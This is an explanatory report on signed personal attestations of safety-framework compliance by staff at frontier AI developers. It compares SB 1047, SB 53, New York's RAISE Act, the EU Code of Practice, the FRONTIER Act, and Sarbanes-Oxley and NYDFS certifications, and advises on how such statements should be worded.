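# Personal attestations of safety practice by staff at AI developers

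## What a personal attestation is

A personal attestation is a signed statement by a named employee or officer that their company did something it had promised, or had a duty, to do. At an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the promises are mostly those in its safety framework, the published rules by which it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. An engineer might sign for the tests she ran on a model before its release, and a chief executive might sign for the conduct of the whole company. Only a few AI developers appear to collect such statements, so much of the evidence on how attestations work comes from finance, aviation, nuclear power, medicine and the military, where conditions differ.

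### Safety frameworks and who can see inside them

AI companies began to publish safety frameworks in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the research organisation that first proposed such frameworks. The core of most frameworks is a conditional promise. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests ("evaluates") new models against it. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) more closely against theft and restrict what users can do with the model. METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared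 has two levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them while it is still in development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously.

Very few people can see whether a company kept these public promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and nearly everyone else, including customers, rivals, governments and, to some extent, senior managers, the board and employees on other projects. Publishing more would help only up to a point. Many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, as Brundage,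 Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Public documents rarely let a reader work out the exact conditions under which a company ran an evaluation, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. For example, the Future of Life Institute's company-by-company rating, *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), lists the extent of implementation at Google DeepMind and Meta as unclear, and credits Anthropic and xAI with substantial implementation based on the companies' own survey answers.

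Legislation has so far narrowed this gap only a little. California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training (Kodama and Chen, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, 2026). The largest of these companies must now comply with the frameworks they publish, but the law contains no systematic way to check that they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and twelve colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that California still needs to build a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

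Two disputes from February 2026 show what information outsiders can lack. The campaigner Gallagher recounts both from the critics' side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In one, Google had released an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new mode scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning, and Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. A spokesperson first told the campaigners that the older model's evaluations applied because the new mode ran on that model, and later added that Google had run further evaluations. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the updated mode, and Gallagher infers that the mode had probably been running on an unannounced model. Somebody at Google knew which model it was and which tests it had gone through. A signed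 statement from that person, listing the model and the tests, would have answered the question or, if false, identified who gave the false answer.

The argument over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to interpret the company's own framework. OpenAI classed the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and critics said the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long stretches. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. Attestations are much better suited to questions of fact than to questions of interpretation like this one. An OpenAI employee who signed that "we followed the framework" would only have repeated the company's reading of it.

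### Four kinds of signed statement

Here, "the signer" means the person who signs, not the company. The signed statement can take several forms. The sample sentences below are invented, as is "the Act" in one of them.

| Term | Meaning | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | A signed statement by a named person that something happened or is true | "I ran the cyberattack evaluations in section 3 of the framework on the release version of the model, and finished them on 4 May." |
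| Certification | An attestation that a law or regulator requires, usually in fixed wording | "I certify under section 12 of the Act that I have reviewed this report and that, to the best of my knowledge, it contains no false statement." |
| Undertaking | A signed promise about future conduct | "Until 31 December I will report every departure from the framework to the board within two working days of learning of it." |
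| Sub-certification | An attestation by a junior employee on which a more senior signer relies | "My team tested every safeguard on the attached list except the two I have marked. I know that the chief safety officer will rely on this statement." |

The best-known certification comes from American company law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 gave the Securities and Exchange Commission 30 days to bring in rules on company reports, and the SEC said in its notice that a company's principal executive and financial officers would have to provide "a specified certification". Because the wording is prescribed, signers cannot negotiate something softer. A chief executive also has to vouch for work that other people did, so many companies have managers further down sign first. The Act does not require these sub-certifications. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, a lawyers' guide to the rules, says they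 can be useful but warns of a chain of signatures in which nobody knows who is ultimately responsible. An AI developer's chief executive is unlikely to have run any evaluations, and so would also be vouching for other people's work.

Regulators sometimes use "attestation" for both statements about the past and promises. *Attestations* (Adamson, 2014), a letter from the director of supervision at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), described an attestation as a personal commitment that specific action "has been taken or will be taken". The FCA still asks for four kinds. In a notification, a senior person agrees to tell the regulator if a risk changes. In an undertaking, they promise to complete an action by a set date and need not report back. In a self-certification, they must also confirm that they have finished, and in a verification, they must supply evidence.

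A reviewer checking whether an AI developer followed its framework can compare an employee's statement about last month's tests with the logs, because the statement is already true or false on the day it is signed. The reviewer can't check a promise about future conduct until time has passed. Employers often put both on one annual form, in which the employee reports on the past year and renews the promise for the next.

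### Practices that share the name

Certification of a company by an outside body is different from a personal attestation. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the international standards organisations, reserves "certification" for a statement by an independent third party and calls a statement by the company itself a "declaration". Under that usage, nothing that employees sign about their own employer is a certification. American securities law does call such statements certifications, and the definition in the table follows the law. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001) as typical cases of certification by an outside body. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, as Homewood and colleagues mention. The certificate conveys an outside body's judgement of the company's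 security arrangements and includes no personal attestation by employees.

A company can also certify something in its own name. In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic suggested that developers should "certify compliance" with their frameworks and that the law should prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. Such a law would expose the company to penalties, but no individual would have to vouch for the claim unless the statute also required an officer to sign.

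Computer security has a separate kind of attestation that involves only machines. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, describes it in an informational document, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. One machine produces evidence about its own state, a second checks the evidence against a policy, and a third uses the result to decide whether to interact with the first. A bank's computers, for example, might refuse to transact with a server that is not in a known good state. The method, which usually relies on cryptographic keys, could help to establish which software an AI developer's servers were running on a given day, but not whether staff read the test results honestly.

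Staff sometimes sign open letters in large numbers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of the leading developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development. The signers made a request and gave an opinion, but they did not vouch for anything their employers had done. Many also withheld their names. The public list had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, when akrolsmir (2026) copied it on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier*. An attestation cannot be anonymous, because nobody could question an unnamed signer or hold them to what they said.

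The accord that executives of six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 comes closer to a personal attestation. The signers were named, and the text covers internal controls and outside audits. But they made promises on behalf of their companies, and none vouched for what their company had already done. The accord is not legally binding and imposes no penalties, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

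### What the signature is for

A signature on an attestation is supposed to inform outsiders, deter the signer from wrongdoing, and give the signer grounds for refusing. Each purpose depends on different conditions, and a scheme can achieve one without the others.

A signed statement is informative if people are more likely to sign it when it is true than when it is false. If every employee would sign regardless of what had happened, a full set of signatures is no evidence that the statement is true. So the signer has to know the facts or have looked into them, and the wording has to be definite enough that it could be wrong. Adamson accepted that the FCA's own requests should likewise be clear, specific and achievable. Signing a false statement must also have bad consequences for the signer that signing a true one does not. Finally, the reader has to be told about exceptions, which are departures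 from the framework that a signer lists in the statement, and about refusals, because a missing signature from the head of security may be the most informative item in the file.

A named signer adds to a company's general assurance a particular person who has something to lose and whom an investigator can question. This makes outside scrutiny easier to carry out and gives the signer a reason to prepare for it. But Brundage and colleagues are right that a statement from inside the company cannot replace that scrutiny. The company is still "checking its own homework", which they say has a poor record in other industries.

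Deterrence works before any outsider reads the statement. An engineer who must attest that a test is complete has a motive to complete it before signing, provided she thinks a false statement would be discovered and would harm her personally. In British finance, the law firm Kingsley Napley warns that signing an attestation leaves an individual open to regulatory action if something goes wrong. This applies only partly to AI developers. The FCA requests attestations from "approved persons", whom it supervises as individuals. Nobody needs a regulator's approval to run safety tests at an AI developer, so the consequences would have to come from the employment contract, general law or a new statute.

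Deterrence also requires that the signer have some influence over what they attest to. Threatening a person who has no say over the release date will not change the date. The penalty must also apply to signers who deliberately avoided learning the facts, because otherwise signers could protect themselves by not asking questions.

Being able to refuse to sign matters most to people without much power. Suppose a manager wants to release a model before an evaluation is finished. If an engineer's signature isn't required, she has to start a dispute to object, and the channels for that can be discouraging. OpenAI's framework allows any employee to raise concerns about violations, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that it guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. If the release depends on her signature, the manager has to ask for it, and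 she can decline because the statement would be false, without accusing anyone. She can still face considerable pressure. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has said, as quoted by Gallagher, that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result.

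An engineer's refusal to sign an attestation matters only if it delays the release. If the release can go ahead without her signature, or her manager can ask a more willing colleague to sign, she has gained little beyond a clear conscience. The request has to reach her while there is still time to finish the test. She also has to be able to refuse without losing her job or her next promotion, and a written promise may not convince her that she can.

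These purposes can conflict. Heavy penalties strengthen deterrence, but they also encourage careful people to add knowledge qualifiers such as "to the best of my knowledge". These limit what the signer vouches for, so the reader learns less. Publishing the names of those who refused to sign would inform outsiders but make refusing harder.

### An invented developer

A hypothetical frontier developer plans to release a new model in three weeks. Its safety framework contains 40 commitments. Some concern a single event, such as running a particular evaluation before release. Others describe a continuing state, such as keeping the model's weights secure, and a few require judgement, such as deciding that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company has 25 possible signers, including researchers, security engineers, team leaders, lawyers and executives, and none has seen first-hand the work on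 all 40 commitments. Engineers are still adjusting the model, so a test that ended this week may have been run on a different version from the one customers will get.

The company has never asked anyone for a signature, but its board now wants signed statements before the release. Management has to decide which commitments the statements should cover, who should sign for each commitment, and what happens if one of the 25 people declines to sign two days before the launch.

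## What AI developers' staff are asked to sign today

Current law gives the hypothetical developer's board little guidance on who should sign the statements it wants. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of each covered developer to sign a statement of its compliance every year, but the governor vetoed it. Later laws place duties mainly on companies, and the most detailed bill now before Congress would require signatures only from outside auditors and assessors.

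### The certifications in SB 1047

The California Legislature's bill SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a "safety and security protocol", much like a safety framework, and implement it as written. The bill's 5 June 2024 draft contained three certifications under penalty of perjury.

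The earliest certification came before training. A developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that the planned model would not come close to having a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties. Usually the basis was that the new model would be no more capable than an existing model that clearly lacked such abilities. The developer had to certify the basis for this determination, which was a prediction because the model did not yet exist.

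After training, the developer had to test the model and certify that it had complied with the bill's safety duties, describing its test methods and results. The certification was due within 30 days after commercial use began.

The last certification was annual and was the only one for which the draft specified a signer, the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer". It covered compliance with all the bill's safety duties, from cybersecurity to the ability to shut the model down. The draft also required the developer to describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that its protocol, even if followed, would fail to prevent harm. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certifications and published summaries of its findings.

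The officer would have had to rely on what other people told her about much of this work, but the June draft did not require sub-certifications from those people or an explanation from her of how she had checked.

### Would an honest mistake have meant prison?

Start-up founders and investors attacked the perjury clause. They feared that a developer could go to prison for being wrong about what a model could do, when nobody can predict this reliably. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that perjury means knowingly lying, and that a good-faith mistake is not a crime.

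California's Penal Code mostly supports Wiener. Under section 118, a person commits perjury by wilfully stating as true a material matter that they know to be false. Suppose a chief technology officer reads a report of the company's biological weapons tests and certifies that the tests took place, but an engineer invented the results. She has not committed perjury if she believed the report, but she has if she knew that nobody ran the tests.

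Section 125 of the same code treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as if they knew it to be false. An officer who certified the tests without asking anyone about them therefore could not count on ignorance as a defence. The rule is sensible for a scheme that relies on signers to look into the facts, but it also gives a careful officer a strong reason to insist on a qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge". The June draft left the format of the annual certification to the Frontier Model Division, so the bill's text did not settle whether an officer could add one.

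The draft gave some protection to people who made honest predictions. It required "reasonable assurance" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, and added that the phrase "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still complied with the exemption rules if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

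This second protection did not extend to the annual certification. The officer who signed it had to rely on the general law of perjury, which protects people from conviction for honest mistakes but not from an investigation into whether the mistakes were honest. The critics were wrong to suggest that a failed prediction alone could send an officer to prison. They had a better case that the clause would make officers cautious about signing, though that was also its purpose.

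### The signature without the perjury clause

In August 2024, Wiener amended the bill to remove the perjury penalty and rename the certifications "statements of compliance". The amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division, so the statements would go to the state's attorney general. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill, presented the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as a response to concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers. He wrote that the bill now created no new criminal liability, but that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies would still apply. An officer who deliberately filed a false statement might therefore still have faced prosecution.

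The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August kept the same signer, the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also included a requirement missing from the June draft. The statement had to describe the process by which the officer verified compliance, including:

- the materials the officer reviewed
- the testing or other evaluation performed to support the statement
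- contact information for any third parties the company relied on to validate compliance.

The attorney general could then have told whether an officer had read the test logs or a two-page summary, and could have asked the outside experts what they had confirmed. The August version was probably a weaker deterrent than the June draft, but its reader would have learned more from it.

Neither version gave the officer much power to stop a release. Under the final text, the first statement was due within 30 days after the developer first put the model to commercial or public use, and then every year. A chief technology officer who thought the company had broken its protocol could have refused to sign, but by then customers might have had the model for a month. A statement with this timetable would not help an engineer at the invented developer who wants to refuse two days before launch.

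The penalties would have fallen on the company, and the penalty section had no separate sanction for the officer who signed. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent risk to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. A false statement that led to no such harm or risk would not have brought this penalty, although the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction.

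From 2026, the bill would also have required an annual audit by an outside firm, with the lead auditor signing the report. The attorney general could then have checked a company officer's signed account of compliance against the auditor's for discrepancies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The veto is therefore weak evidence about whether a later governor or legislature would accept a requirement for an officer's signature.

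### State laws that put the duty on the company

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, omits the officer's statement of compliance. It instead prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer for making a prohibited statement or failing to follow its framework.

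The good-faith exemption would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI had publicly claimed to have followed its framework, a court would have to decide whether the company's interpretation of the disputed wording was honest and reasonable.

SB 53 also differs from SB 1047, which would have required a statement of compliance every year. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework and a report on each new frontier model, but not to declare each year that they complied. A company that publishes only what the law requires gives investigators fewer claims to check.

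New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes much the same approach. The state's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to file required reports or for making false statements. The penalties are again on the company, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a related frontier-safety statute, SB 315.

A cost of $1 million is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue but would ruin most employees. This difference is one reason to consider personal signatures, though also a reason to be careful about which employees sign.

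### The European Code of Practice

Companies, rather than individual employees, sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way for them to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, signatories promise to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models and to report on this work to the European Commission's AI Office.

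The chapter comes closest to personal responsibility where it requires signatories to allocate responsibility for managing these risks across the company, including among its executives and the body that oversees them. A company that has done this can at least identify who should know whether a given safeguard is working, but the Code does not require that person to sign a statement that it is.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. This is far more than the American state laws allow, and the company again pays the fine.

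### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Its heaviest duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

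A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have to report whether the company "substantially complied" and describe and explain any material deviations. These correspond to the exceptions a signer would list in an attestation, but here an outsider lists them. The auditor would also have to assess whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough power to do it. The lead auditor would then sign to certify the results. At a very large developer, a senior official of a licensed verification body would also certify that the body's own assessment is accurate and omits nothing material.

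No officer or employee of the developer has to sign anything comparable. A large developer must register with the Department of Commerce and name three contacts, including one to receive inquiries, but those people do not vouch for the company's conduct.

The bill's rules on false statements vary by document. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in that report, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a false claim left uncorrected for 30 days could cost up to $30 million.

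The standard is stricter for the report that a very large developer files after an outside assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report carries the same maximum penalty, but the clause omits the word "knowingly". The clause on false information in the company's registration omits it too, though the penalty is only $10,000 a day. On this wording, a company could owe a penalty for a material error that none of its staff had noticed. Employers facing such a rule would have a good reason to collect sub-certifications from the people who supply the facts.

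These provisions do not expressly cover what employees tell the annual auditor. The auditor is entitled to see records and speak to staff, and the company can be fined if it refuses access. But if a team leader tells the auditor that a test was complete when it was not, the bill has no specific penalty for that answer, for either the company or the team leader. General federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal agency, but the auditor is a private firm. A signed statement from the team leader would at least preserve the answer and show who gave it.

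The bill sets a prison sentence of up to ten years for people who wilfully violate an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, but no prison sentence for signing or publishing a false safety report.

The bill could also have prevented states from reviving the idea in SB 1047. As introduced, it would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause. A state law requiring an officer to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance would probably count as a catastrophic risk disclosure requirement, because the statement would disclose how the company manages its risks.

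The sponsors have since changed course. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stay in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the final text follows that summary, a state could argue that an officer's certification gives more protection than an audit alone. The sponsors had not released the revised text by 29 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, is drafting a competing bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

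### Approvals inside the companies

Some developers' frameworks specify who approves safety decisions. In the versions of its framework that applied in 2025, Anthropic gave the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" the final decision on whether a model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, and the company's leadership decided.

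An approval of this kind is a decision that the company may go ahead, whereas an attestation states that something is true. The approver usually relies on a report that other people wrote, and if the report is wrong, can say that the decision was reasonable given what it contained. The people who wrote the report may not have signed for any particular fact. To turn the approval into an attestation, the company would have to add a statement that could be true or false, such as "I have checked that every evaluation listed here was run on the version we are releasing". Neither company's 2025 framework required the approver to sign such a statement or other staff to sign an annual undertaking.

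The White House Accord of September 2026 did not require the executives who signed it to report later, under their own names, on whether their companies had kept its promises. Each company could easily add such a report by having the same executive sign an annual statement listing which promised controls were in place and which were not.

The table compares these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act entry follows the July 2026 text.

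| Arrangement | Status | Who has the duty | Who signs | Cost of a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Replaced by later amendments | Company, with a named rank of officer for the annual certification | Chief technology officer or more senior | Perjury, if the signer knew it was false |
| SB 1047, as passed | Vetoed in September 2024 | Company, with the same rank of officer | Chief technology officer or more senior; lead auditor signs the audit | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost (30% for later violations), only if there was harm or imminent risk; existing law on false documents |
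| SB 53 (California) | In force | Company | No officer's statement of compliance | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect January 2027 | Company | No officer's statement of compliance found | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, supported by the AI Act | Company | The company, on joining | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
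| FRONTIER Act | Sponsors are revising it | Company | Lead auditor; at very large developers, also the verification body's lead official | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10,000 a day for false registration details |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Company | Chief executives and other leaders, as a promise | None |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks | Company policy | Named roles or groups approve decisions | Annual staff undertakings: none found | None specified for an individual approver |

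## Writing the statement

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice provides a statement for an AI developer's staff to sign, so the hypothetical developer has to write its own. Its lawyers could start from two certifications that American companies already use. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, executives certify their company's financial reports. Banks, insurers and other firms licensed by New York State file a certification about their cybersecurity. The New York certification is the closer match because its signers state that their company followed a set of protective rules for a whole year. But a regulator wrote those rules, whereas an AI developer writes its own safety framework and often words it loosely.

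### The certification in section 302

The chief executive and the chief financial officer each sign a section 302 certification with every annual and quarterly report. The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) set out the original elements. Each officer certifies that:

1. the officer has reviewed the report
2. based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact that readers need in order not to be misled
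3. based on the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition, results and cash flows
4. the officers are responsible for the company's "disclosure controls", the procedures that bring important information to them in time to report it, and have designed these controls, evaluated them within the past 90 days and reported their conclusions
5. the officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the financial controls, and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by others with a significant role in those controls
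6. the report indicates whether the controls changed significantly after the evaluation.

A chief executive who arranged never to hear bad news could honestly sign the second and third points. The fourth largely prevents this, because it also requires the officers to vouch for the channels through which bad news should reach them. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be "Every failed safety test reaches me within one working day, and on 2 May I checked that this procedure works."

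The fifth point concerns disclosure to auditors and directors, who can act on a weakness without publishing it. Such disclosure would suit an AI developer, since a public list of weaknesses in its safeguards could help attackers.

The SEC forbade any change to the wording that company officers sign, according to the law firm Dorsey's *Sarbanes-Oxley Update* (2002), so every company's officers vouch for the same things. But because they sign the same sentences every quarter, whatever has happened, a reader learns little from the text beyond the fact that they signed. An AI developer could keep the opening and closing sentences of its statement fixed and leave space between them for dates, versions and results.

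### Past conduct or future promise

The wrong tense can make a certification ambiguous, as it did in New York's rule 23 NYCRR 500. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) includes both the old and new wording of section 500.17(b). Under the old wording, a firm filed a statement "covering the prior calendar year" which certified that it "is in compliance". A firm that lacked a required safeguard until December would be in compliance when it filed in February, but would have broken the rule for most of the year the statement covered. Since the amendment, firms have certified that they "materially complied" during the prior calendar year.

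"We follow our safety framework" is unclear about what period it covers. An AI developer that wants to know about past conduct should write the statement in the past tense and give start and end dates.

A promise is more useful for duties that continue after a model's release, such as keeping its weights secure. The signer knows in advance what she'll have to account for, and she can repeat the promise in the past tense in next year's attestation. But a signer should promise only what she controls. An engineer can promise to report any departure from the framework within two days, but not that the company will never release a model early, because other people decide that.

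### Fact or opinion

Deciding whether accounts "fairly present" a company's finances takes some judgement. The SEC interpreted the phrase to cover not only compliance with accounting rules but also the choice of suitable accounting policies and any further disclosure investors need for an accurate and complete picture. An officer whose accounts follow every rule can therefore still sign falsely if she knows the overall picture is misleading.

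A similar opinion would be valuable at an AI developer. An engineer might run every test in the framework but prompt the model so poorly that it fails tasks it could have done. "I ran the tests" would be true, but the scores would be weak evidence of the danger. METR found that seven of twelve published frameworks included an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. A signer could address this by writing, "I believe these scores are a fair picture of what the model can do."

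Opinions are hard to prove false, however, and many frameworks consist largely of terms that call for an opinion. In the 2025 versions that METR quoted, OpenAI required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Amazon promised "appropriate safeguards". If an employee signs a statement that the safeguards were appropriate, a critic can't prove it false just by disagreeing. The critic would need evidence that the employee didn't believe it, such as a message she sent to a colleague that day calling the safeguards useless. Accountants have detailed standards and long practice for judging whether an opinion was reasonable, but AI evaluators have much less of either.

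The best solution is probably to ask the signer to state the facts first, then give her opinion and her reasons in a separate sentence. If the opinion later looks wrong, a reviewer can see whether she misreported the facts or drew a poor conclusion from accurate ones.

### One commitment or the whole framework

If the statement covers the whole framework, a company cannot limit it to the commitments it kept. This scope also matches that of the duty under SB 53.

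An unqualified statement that a developer kept every commitment on a long list is likely to be false. Suppose a developer has a 98 percent chance of keeping each of 40 commitments, independently of the others. Its chance of keeping all 40 is 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. In most years a careful officer would have to refuse to sign, and the company would be tempted to find a less careful one.

New York's amendment reduced this problem by adding the word "material". BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?* explains that firms now have to certify only material compliance, so a trivial lapse no longer prevents them from signing. However, the signer has to decide which lapses were trivial, and the amendment doesn't define "material". It does make a material failure lasting any 24-hour period a violation, so a lapse of one day can count.

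Separate statements for each commitment avoid this difficulty, since each one is true or false on its own. Big I New York, an insurance agents' association, already does something similar informally. It gives members a checklist that breaks the state's cybersecurity rule into yes-or-no questions, such as whether their agency has carried out a risk assessment. Narrow questions are easier to answer honestly than "Did you comply?"

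If each commitment has a separate statement, nobody may notice when one is missing. The hypothetical developer could collect 39 accurate statements and overlook the commitment it broke. It therefore also needs a covering statement that lists all 40 commitments and shows which have a signed statement.

Each statement should also give the date of the framework version it refers to. New York phased in its amendments from November 2023 to November 2025, and Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series* notes that the certification due in April 2026 was the first to cover all of them. Firms had been certifying compliance with "this Part" each year while its content changed. AI developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes shortly before a release, so the signer and the reader may take "our safety framework" to mean different versions.

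### With or without a knowledge qualifier

In section 302, "based on my knowledge" applies only to the second and third points, which concern a report that many people helped to write. The officers vouch for their own actions, such as reviewing the report and informing the auditors, without that qualifier. The signed certificates keep this distinction. In Freedom Holding Corp.'s *Certification of Principal Financial Officer*, the officer states without qualification that he has reviewed the quarterly report, and uses "based on my knowledge" only in his statements about its contents.

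An AI developer should copy this division. An engineer who ran a test doesn't need to say she ran it "to the best of my knowledge". She does need a qualifier to say that nobody else ran the test and got a worse result, because someone may have run it without telling her. When a signer relies on other people's work, naming her source is more informative than a general qualifier, because a reviewer who reads "according to the server log, which I read on 13 May" knows where to look.

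The argument against any qualifier is that it rewards ignorance. New York's certification has none, but the regulation lets the Department consider the firm's good faith, and whether the violation was inadvertent, reckless or deliberate, when it sets a penalty. This arrangement is attractive for an AI developer too, because the statement can be plain and definite while the company can still treat an honest mistake more leniently than a lie. But the signers have to trust the company to do so, and careful ones may prefer to have the protection in the statement itself.

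The exact wording may also affect enforcement less than lawyers' attention to it suggests. Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020) reviewed five years of SEC enforcement and found the agency reluctant to pursue section 302 violations without underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity.

### A duty to inquire first

The SEC expected each company to develop its own procedure for reviewing a report before certifying it, rather than setting one for all companies. It recommended a committee to decide which information was important enough to disclose. FindLaw advised signers to read and understand the entire filing and be ready to explain why they believed each statement in it.

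New York is stricter and requires a certification to rest on "data and documentation sufficient to accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance. This includes documents from employees and outside suppliers where necessary. The firm must keep this material, along with records of any systems that needed material improvement, for five years in case the Department asks for it.

Such inquiries inform the signer and produce facts that a reviewer can check. If an engineer attests that she read the complete test log on 13 May, access records should show that she opened it.

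Making inquiries before signing takes time, which is scarce three weeks before a release. Signers may also carry out the listed steps and stop there, even if something else looks wrong. A short list of specific inquiries would take less time, for example reading the log, checking the model version and asking the other testers whether any run failed. The signer should then add that she knows of nothing else that would make the statement misleading, which follows the second point of section 302.

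### Room for exceptions

Before November 2023, a New York firm that had missed a requirement had no truthful form to file, because the form for the regulator stated that the firm complied. It had to document the areas that needed material improvement and its plans to fix them, but it kept those records itself and had to produce them only for an inspection.

The amendment introduced a second form, an acknowledgment of noncompliance. In it, the firm admits that it didn't materially comply with all the requirements during the year, identifies every section it failed to follow, and describes the nature and extent of each failure. It also gives a timetable for fixing the failures or confirms that it has already fixed them. The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must sign whichever form the firm files.

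This gives an honest executive an alternative to signing a false certificate. It also gives the regulator a signed list of the firm's violations, so some executives will still be tempted to call a serious failure immaterial. The Department must consider good faith and cooperation in setting penalties, but the regulation doesn't guarantee leniency to firms that admit violations.

The invented developer could improve on New York's arrangement by using a single form with a required field for exceptions. A signer with nothing to report would write "none", which is itself a claim that could be false. For each exception, she would give the commitment, the dates, the reason and the name of anyone who approved it. A manager reading 25 of these forms would come to see exceptions as normal, whereas a separate form for noncompliance might look like an admission of wrongdoing.

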